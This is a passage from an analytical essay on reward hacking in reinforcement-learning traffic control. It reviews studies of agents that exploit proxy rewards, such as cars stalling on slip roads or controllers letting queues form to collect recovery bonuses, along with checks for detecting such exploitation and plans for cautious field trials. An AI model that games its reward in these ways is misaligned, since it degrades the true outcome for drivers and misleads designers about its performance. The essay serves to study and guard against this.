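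A potential-based version of the term would remove this loophole, but it would also defeat the term's purpose. Sun and colleagues add the term to change which policy is best, because they want the agent to stop short of the critical accumulation. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so it might speed up training but couldn't give the agent a lasting reason to keep spare room.

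One solution is to penalize the level of traffic instead of changes in it, for instance with a small penalty at every step for each car above 3,600. The agent can't gain reward from this term by repeatedly raising and lowering traffic, because the term is never above zero. The penalty would still change the policy, as intended, and it would reduce the number of completed trips if the designer set the threshold too low.

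### Faster cars and longer journeys

Designers often reward a proxy that is easy to measure instead of the true goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a traffic example, in which simulated cars join a motorway. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving. A trained policy set the acceleration of the others, using the positions and speeds of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The true goal was a short average commute, but the policy earned reward for a high average speed.

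Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road and never merged. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because one car was stuck.

For example, suppose one car joins 19 others. If all 20 then travel at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If the joining car stops instead and the rest travel at 20, the average rises to 19, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

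Pan and colleagues tested four flawed rewards on a traffic task, and three of them led to worse results on the true goal. One of the three measured speed only near the merge. In all three cases, results worsened suddenly as the networks grew, so a trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

More capable agents were often worse in other ways too. When the researchers gave the cars finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward hardly changed but the true reward fell. In a pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. Richer observations probably explain most of the perimeter controller's success, but these results suggest they could also help an agent exploit a flawed reward.

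### When a good proxy stops being one

Average speed is a plausible measure because, when people drive normally, higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, here a model of human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

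The definition distinguishes a proxy reward that the agent exploits from a reward that never made sense. It also sets a clear threshold, so a mediocre policy that still outperforms human driving doesn't count as hacking.

They tested it in the same traffic simulator, where the true reward is the total commute time with a minus sign in front:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
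| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed but kept close to human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on speed alone made the result about 25 times worse than human driving, because the trained cars blocked the slip roads. With a penalty for straying from human driving, the same proxy produced 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. These are medians of five training runs. The third row uses the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the true reward.

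In their 2022 study, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between speed and the true reward in the merging task, although most of their other proxies correlated positively with the true reward. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a proxy's correlation with the true reward depends on whose driving the researchers measure. Pan and colleagues measured it over whole runs of their own trained policies, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it over individual moments of human-like driving.

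The penalty comes from a theorem. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let D measure how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. If each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1 standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If D is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward might get worse.

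D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a policy spends time in situations that the base policy rarely encounters. If human drivers spend 5% of their time stationary on a slip road and the new policy spends 10%, D is about 0.05. If the new policy spends 50%, D is about 4.3. If human drivers never stop there but the new policy does, the theorem guarantees nothing.

A disruption can cause this kind of departure even if the policy stays the same. A correlation measured on ordinary days may not hold after a third of the lanes close, because the closure puts traffic in states that the base policy rarely reached. The theorem also compares two policies in the same environment, so a researcher can't use human driving on open roads as the base for a policy that drives with lanes closed. The researcher has to run the base policy under the same disruption and measure the correlation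 there.

Even then, the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. It can rule out a loss only when its right-hand side is positive, and researchers need an estimate of r to calculate that side.

### Queues outside the protected district

In perimeter control, measuring too small an area is the easiest way to produce the same failure. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

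Suppose the designer of the invented district rewards average speed inside it. Traffic moves 75% faster with 1,000 cars than with 4,000, so the reward is higher, but the district completes only 2.6 trips per second instead of 6. If 6 cars per second want to enter, about 12,000 cars are queuing outside after an hour, and the queue doesn't affect the reward.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by counting trips in both regions, and the 10% minimum on admissions stops their controller from shutting drivers out completely. But their reward is still a proxy for total time spent (TTS). If 1,000 cars finish their trips after 170 minutes instead of 10, the number of completed trips is the same, but TTS is about 2,700 vehicle-hours higher. Discounting gives more weight to trips completed earlier, which makes the reward a closer but still imperfect match for TTS.

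The bigger gap is that the simulation doesn't model the queue at the district's boundary. In training, a controller could learn to hold back more cars than the approach roads can store without being penalised for it. On a real street, those cars would also delay drivers who aren't going to the centre. For work on this problem, Sun and colleagues point to a 2025 perimeter-control study in which Kampitakis and Vlahogianni try to minimise the relative length of the queues.

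TTS can fall even when some drivers wait much longer. If a controller delays 100 drivers at the boundary by an hour each and saves 10,000 drivers in the centre 40 seconds each, TTS falls by about 11 vehicle-hours. Many cities would reject that trade. For those cities, TTS is also a proxy, and the true objective needs a limit on how long anyone waits.

### How a recovery bonus can pay for a queue

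An agent that earns reward for recovering from disruptions needs something to recover from. Suppose a controller loses 1 point per waiting car in each step and earns 5 points for every car by which the queue shrinks. It can prevent the queue altogether, which scores zero, or it can do this:

| Step | Cars waiting at the end | Waiting cost | Recovery bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
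| 2 | 200 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | −300 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | −200 | +500 |
| 5 | 100 | −100 | +500 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +500 |

The agent earns a bonus of 1,500 points and loses 900 for waiting, so it gains 600 points by letting a queue form and clearing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, it still gains about 250. The bonus has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because it rewards movement in the right direction without penalizing movement in the wrong one. Subtracting 5 points for every car that joins the queue would cancel the bonus, leaving only the waiting penalty.

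A different bonus could make the agent prolong a real disruption. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for every step in which the queue shrinks and loses 0.1 points for each car still waiting after each step. Clearing 300 cars in three steps then earns 120 points in total. Clearing them in ten steps earns 365, although the drivers wait much longer. This bonus rewards the agent for each step, as the slope term of the perimeter controller does.

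A reward for antifragility itself is easy to exploit. If the reward is the agent's performance under disruption minus its performance in calm, the agent can raise it by doing worse in calm. An agent that scores 100 in calm and 80 in a surge gets −20. If it lets its calm score drop to 70, it gets +10 and appears to gain from disruption. Xiang and colleagues' recovery index, which adds up the shortfall from normal performance, gives the agent no reason to create a queue. But the designer has to fix the normal level in advance, or the agent could shrink the shortfall by doing worse in calm.

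These examples are derived from invented rewards and show only that the incentive exists. An agent might never find the profitable behaviour, or might find a better one.

### Agents that change their own future conditions

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner acts on such an incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learning method would tend to pick up that behaviour with enough training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. In the example above, the incentive to form a queue is present, but a particular training method may or may not reveal it.

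One of their tests is a repeated game in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the agent's objective includes only the current round's reward. The agent should therefore defect every time. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up immediate reward to improve later rounds, which the designer did not intend.

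Simple learning algorithms almost always passed. Many agents failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A copy that had been cooperating tended to have better conditions, so it scored well and spread through the population. Some agents also failed without this selection. With Q-learning, a common method, three of the five runs that the paper shows settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

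The comparison with traffic is limited because a perimeter controller is supposed to change future traffic, and its discount factor of 0.9 makes future rewards count in training. Designers want that influence to reduce congestion. It becomes a problem only if the controller can increase its reward by creating congestion first.

The result on selection is more directly relevant because researchers usually train many policies and keep the one that scores best, which is a mild form of population-based training. If they choose by a recovery score, they could pick a policy that lets queues form, even though no single training run was meant to produce that behavior. The same could happen with curricula that make disruptions easier when an agent does badly, because a policy that does badly at the right moments would face easier disruptions later.

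Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so each one's actions affect the learner that follows it. This reduced failures in the game to nearly the normal rate, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what readers wanted. It would suit a traffic controller even less, because a controller that never faced the queues it created would have no incentive to prevent them.

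### Four checks and their limits

The most important check is to score every policy on the true objective, whatever reward it trained on. For a traffic controller, that means counting the time of every driver, including those in queues outside the district and those who never finish their trips. Sun and colleagues already do much of this by training policies on completed trips and judging them on TTS. The tester should also confirm that every car that enters the simulation either leaves it or is still there at the end. Pan and colleagues found that some agents in an Atari game exploited a bug that held their plane still while the game ran on. If a traffic simulator deleted cars when a region was full, an agent would similarly gain from causing gridlock.

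A good score applies only to the conditions and network tested. In the merging task, the policy that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy came from a network with only four hidden units. The perimeter controller has two layers of 64, which is small by modern standards, but that doesn't make it safe. Researchers need to repeat the test whenever they enlarge the network, add sensors or allow finer control.

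On real streets, it may be impossible to measure the true objective often enough. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. For the policies trained on average speed in the merging task, the three detectors scored between 53% and 71%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so these alarms can't replace measuring the true objective.

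Researchers should also keep disruptions independent of the agent's actions by drawing the size and timing of each one before a run starts and replaying the same list for every policy they compare. Sun and colleagues set their disruptions in advance, so their agent couldn't get an easier surge by performing badly. But the agent can still create congestion under a fixed list. Running the policy without disruptions helps to expose this, because the policy must then have caused any queue that an ordinary controller would have avoided.

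Independence also makes the test less realistic, because drivers change their routes in response to delays and a long queue may cause accidents. A second round of tests should let demand react to the controller, as it does in Xiang and colleagues' simulation, and keep the fixed list for comparison.

The third check is to train a second policy without the shaping bonus and compare the two policies on the true objective. For the perimeter controller, the version with the redundancy term had a slightly lower TTS at the largest loss of capacity, which is some evidence against serious exploitation there. Exploitation can still be hidden in an average, since an agent might use the term well while a surge builds and waste time collecting it afterwards. Recording the bonus separately from completed trips would help. If the bonus keeps rising during training while TTS stays flat, the researchers should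 examine the agent's behavior. Switching the bonus off only when scoring a finished policy isn't enough, because training with the bonus has already shaped the policy.

Finally, researchers can test closed loops by steering the simulator through actions that return traffic to its starting state and adding up the shaping terms. A positive total indicates a possible exploit, and an optimiser can search for the sequence of actions with the highest total. This test takes little computation and would have found the loop of 400 and 100 cars before anyone trained an agent.

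Such a search needs a strict definition of returning to the starting state. If the district holds the same number of cars but more are heading out, the traffic is in a different state, and a positive total reward may reflect real progress. The previous slope and control setting must also match, since both affect the next reward. The search can miss loops, and finding one with a positive total doesn't prove exploitation. The tester therefore has to compare the loop's full reward, including completed trips and damping, with that of the best alternative from the same starting traffic.

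## Deciding how much disruption to allow after deployment

A controller can pass every simulated test and still fail in conditions that nobody simulated. Some researchers therefore want operators to keep stress-testing their systems after deployment. For traffic control, the evidence so far supports only a cautious version of this. The controller should start without control of the signals, be exposed only to disruptions that would have happened anyway, and stop learning during them.

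### The case for testing after release

In *Position*, Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee argue that a one-off test before release gives false confidence, because conditions change, designers have gaps in their knowledge, and a system that meets no new challenges can lose abilities. They want controlled exposure to rare events, monitoring for new kinds of attack, and safe stress tests to become standard practice during deployment. One of their examples is chatbots, whose users often find ways around the safety rules within days of an update.

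Jin and Lee accept much of the objection that safety-critical systems need caution rather than experiments. They would keep conventional safeguards and run the stress tests in simulations or on a small scale, where the system can recover from a failure. If only a live test will work, they ask for users' consent and a fallback. Jin also suggested in 2024 that a system may learn more from natural disturbances than from engineered ones. This approach suits roads, where football matches, storms and burst pipes already disrupt traffic.

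Simulated failures don't harm the city, but they can't reveal dangers that the simulator leaves out. A small live test can miss dangers that appear only at a larger scale. The invented district from earlier sections completes trips fastest with 4,000 cars and jams at 8,000. A trial with 2,000 cars would reveal little about how quickly traffic collapses beyond 6,000.

### Acting on a distorted picture

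Jin and Lee model this problem with two versions of the environment, the real one and one with distorted probabilities and rewards. The distortions come from cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge losses and unlikely events. The agent chooses the policy that is best in the distorted version, then has to use it in the real one.

Suppose a traffic policy runs a district's roads close to capacity. It scores 100 on most days, but on one day in 100 it causes gridlock and scores −900, so its true average is 90. The designer's simulator cannot produce gridlock, so the policy averages 100 there. A second policy leaves more spare capacity and averages 98 in the simulator. The designer therefore picks the first policy, although the second has a higher true average of 97.

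The robustness gap is the true value lost by such a choice. Let V be a policy's true value and W its value in the simulator. Let p be the policy that is truly best and q the one that the simulator ranks first. Three numbers describe the simulator's mistakes: it misjudges q by at least c, it misjudges p by at most ε, and it prefers q to p by at most δ. The proof then takes four lines:

1. V(p) − V(q) = [V(p) − W(p)] + [W(p) − W(q)] + [W(q) − V(q)]
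2. V(p) − W(p) ≥ −ε and W(p) − W(q) ≥ −δ
3. W(q) − V(q) ≥ c
4. V(p) − V(q) ≥ c − δ − ε

Line 3 assumes that the simulator overrates q. The simulator can't underrate q by c if c is greater than ε, because q would then be truly better than p, which is supposed to be the best policy.

With c = 10, δ = 2 and ε = 1, the gap is at least 7. The gap between the two traffic policies is exactly this minimum, since 97 − 90 = 7.

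The bound assumes such a mistake without explaining why a simulator would make it. A large error alone isn't enough to cause a gap. If the simulator overrated every policy by 10, it would still rank them correctly, and the bound would show no gap because ε would also be 10.

### Why "inevitable" claims too much

Jin and Lee say that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. Their theorem shows only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted picture of the environment whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality. It doesn't show that every complex AI system has such a picture.

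Read literally, the theorem is also false for some environments. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are equally good, so no distortion can do harm.

The theorem adapts a weaker result by Lee, Park and colleagues (2024). *A Black Swan Hypothesis* shows that in some environment with three states and two steps, distorted probabilities change which policy looks best. The result does not cover the size of the loss, which could be trivial.

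Lee, Park and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap between a policy's perceived and true value. The bound holds only under certain conditions and falls to zero as people correct their perceptions. In the printed formula, it is positive only if the losses that people badly misjudge cover more than half of the range of possible losses. The bound measures the error in the estimate but doesn't measure how bad the resulting decision is.

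Another theorem estimates how soon an agent will encounter one of these misjudged events. It assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step, but city streets can't go from empty to gridlocked in three minutes.

A weaker claim is enough to justify continued testing. If a type of disruption has a 10% chance of happening each year, it has about a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Operators should expect it, although a good controller may cope. Jin and Lee also point to a series of attacks on machine-learning systems that researchers considered unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated them. I think this history supports their proposal better than the theorem does, because it shows that experts keep leaving things out of their models.

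### What is missing before field use

Sun and colleagues describe several steps needed to turn their perimeter controller into a deployable prototype. They simulate traffic in whole regions, so they recommend further tests in software such as SUMO, which simulates individual vehicles. Engineers would also have to choose which traffic lights form the boundary and deal with queues that spill back from it. The current model covers only one mode of transport, so it can't show how those queues would affect buses.

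Sun and colleagues' simulations leave out sensor errors. They expect these errors to cause only a minor loss compared with what the controller saves in a disruption, but they haven't tested this.

The Zurich test shows how much a simulation based on real data can still differ from the real city. The region has 500 road detectors, and the largest of the ten surges taken from the 2021 records was 24.5% above the previous year's average traffic. But so few trips crossed between the two halves of the city centre that perimeter control would have had little effect, so the starting points of some trips were moved to the other half.

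The detectors had also recorded little heavy congestion, so Sun and colleagues used a partly theoretical method to complete the congested side of the MFD. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but the simulator is least supported by evidence where gridlock begins. A controller trained there could easily learn the kind of distorted picture that Jin and Lee describe.

The traffic-light study by Xiang and colleagues is also based on simulation, and neither study includes a field trial. According to HEP Journals, the controller still needs to be calibrated with local data, comply with signal-safety rules and be validated in real disruptions with human oversight.

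The EU project AntifragiCity may eventually provide some field evidence. According to CORDIS, the project will monitor disruptions in near real time, help officials choose responses and simulate longer-term measures such as adaptive traffic management. Cardiff University leads the €4 million project, which has demonstration cities in Greece (Larissa), Ukraine (Odesa) and Slovakia (Bratislava). According to the Municipality of Larissa, the project lasts 36 months and its participants include ETH Zurich, where most of the perimeter controller's designers work.

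In June 2026, the results page of CORDIS's *AntifragiCity* entry listed two documents, a map of urban disruptions and a communications plan, neither of which tests a controller. The list may be incomplete, because the page's automatic search for other publications had failed. Rezgui's (2025) working draft of the map describes a catalogue of disruptions that will support later tools.

Another project draft, *Antifragile Urban Mobility System* (2025), proposes an "Antifragility Factor" based on an analysis of 123 studies. It describes the factor's threshold as the project's own choice, not a standard, so the project should fix the threshold before seeing any results.

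### Five steps towards live control

Jin and Lee recommend realistic simulators, gradual rollouts and fallback modes. A city also needs a period in which the controller only watches, and rules for ending the trial. A sensible order would be:

1. Simulate individual streets. The simulation should include faulty sensors, full approach roads and buses. Testers should also repeat the checks for exploitation, because a more detailed simulator gives the agent more to exploit.
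2. Run the controller without authority. It receives live data and recommends settings while the existing controller operates the signals. This can expose missing data, erratic recommendations and conditions unlike those in training. It can't show how traffic would have responded to the recommendations, because the existing controller is still making the decisions.
3. Limit the exposure. A website can try an update on 1% of its users, but drivers share the same streets. A city has to limit the hours, the stretch of boundary and the size of the changes instead. It should start on ordinary days and move on to surges that it can predict, such as football matches.
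4. Keep a fallback controller ready. If it relies on the same detectors as the trained controller, one fault can disable both, so a fixed timetable may be a safer choice than model predictive control. Testers should start the fallback from heavy congestion as well as normal traffic, because it may have to take over in the middle of a jam.
5. Set stopping rules before the trial begins. Some should return control to the fallback within minutes, and others should end the whole trial.

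The city needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit on each action, because small effects can add up. Suppose 4 cars per second arrive to cross, and the trained controller may admit up to 10 percentage points more of them than the fallback would. This allows 72 extra cars in a three-minute step, but 1,440 in an hour if the controller always uses its full allowance.

### How early to stop

A stopping rule has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still clear the congestion. Suppose the fallback can't reduce the flow into the invented district below 4.5 cars per second. The district can then recover only if it holds fewer than 6,000 cars, because above that number it completes fewer than 4.5 trips per second.

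If 8 cars enter the district per second, the number inside rises from 5,000 to 6,000 in about six minutes. A rule that hands over control at 5,000 leaves time for two control steps, while waiting until 5,800 leaves about one minute, less than a single step.

If the district has also lost 20% of its capacity, the point of no return falls to 5,000, so the first rule would also act too late. A good rule therefore has to use both the trip completion rate and the number of cars. It should also hand over control when the queue outside approaches a junction that the city needs to keep clear, or when the detectors give conflicting readings.

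The robustness-gap bound gives a rule for when to end the trial. Lines 1 to 4 of the proof hold for any two policies p and q if q scores higher in the simulator than in reality, so p can be the fallback and q the trained controller. Suppose the trained controller scores 2 points higher than the fallback in the simulator, and the fallback's simulated score is within 1 point of its real score. If the trained controller's real score is more than 3 points below its simulated score, the fallback is better and the trial should end.

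This rule is useful because only one controller can operate the streets on a given day. The simulated and real days need similar conditions, and the city should average over enough days that one bad morning doesn't determine the result.

Even a trial without failures can't rule out rare disasters. If a controller gets through 100 rush hours without gridlock, the risk could still be as high as 3% per rush hour at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 rush hours without gridlock, or roughly 12 years of weekday mornings, so the city still needs the fallback after a successful trial.

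### When to freeze learning

A policy that keeps learning becomes a new, untested policy with every update. If the city freezes the policy, it runs the version it tested but gives up improvement over time, which is the kind of gain Jin and Lee want.

Even when performance is the only concern, learning continuously isn't always best. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that alternate between updating a policy and holding it fixed. The paper gives the example of a system that can predict that a user's tastes will change but not when, so it can adapt too early or too late.

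One paper derived an upper limit on dynamic regret, the loss compared with the best policy at each moment. Constant updating gives the lowest limit when conditions stay the same, but holding the policy fixed for some steps can lower the limit when conditions change. In one example, a reward changes suddenly during an interval of six steps. The part of the limit that comes from changing conditions is 3 with constant updating, but 1 with four steps of updating followed by two of holding.

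Part of this advantage arises because the limit counts only the change that has built up since the start of each phase, so beginning a hold restarts the count. A lower limit doesn't guarantee lower regret. The paper's experiments give more direct support for pausing updates, since constant updating didn't always earn the highest average reward for two simulated robots whose rewards changed over time. But the theory assumes that conditions don't change too abruptly, and a sudden tunnel closure might break that assumption. The main reason to freeze a traffic controller during a disruption is still that nobody has tested the updates.

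A city can recover some of the lost improvement by freezing the live policy and training a copy on recorded traffic. Engineers then test the copy and install it if it does better. Jin and Lee criticise updates in separate cycles because such updates tend to fix weaknesses only after someone has found them. They prefer adaptation in close to real time, which leaves less time for testing.

The loss from waiting for an update depends on how long the new conditions last. Suppose a bridge closes permanently, and a frozen controller loses 5 points a day until engineers install an update after 30 days, for a total of 150. A controller that learns live might recover steadily over ten days and lose only about 25, which saves 125 points. But if a bad update could cause gridlock and lose 2,500 points, live learning is worthwhile only when the chance of gridlock is below 5%.

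Live learning is much less useful for short disruptions. Sun and colleagues' policies went through 25 disrupted episodes, and a city with ten disrupted rush hours a year would take two and a half years to have as many. By then, engineers could have replayed each of those rush hours thousands of times in a simulator without delaying any drivers.
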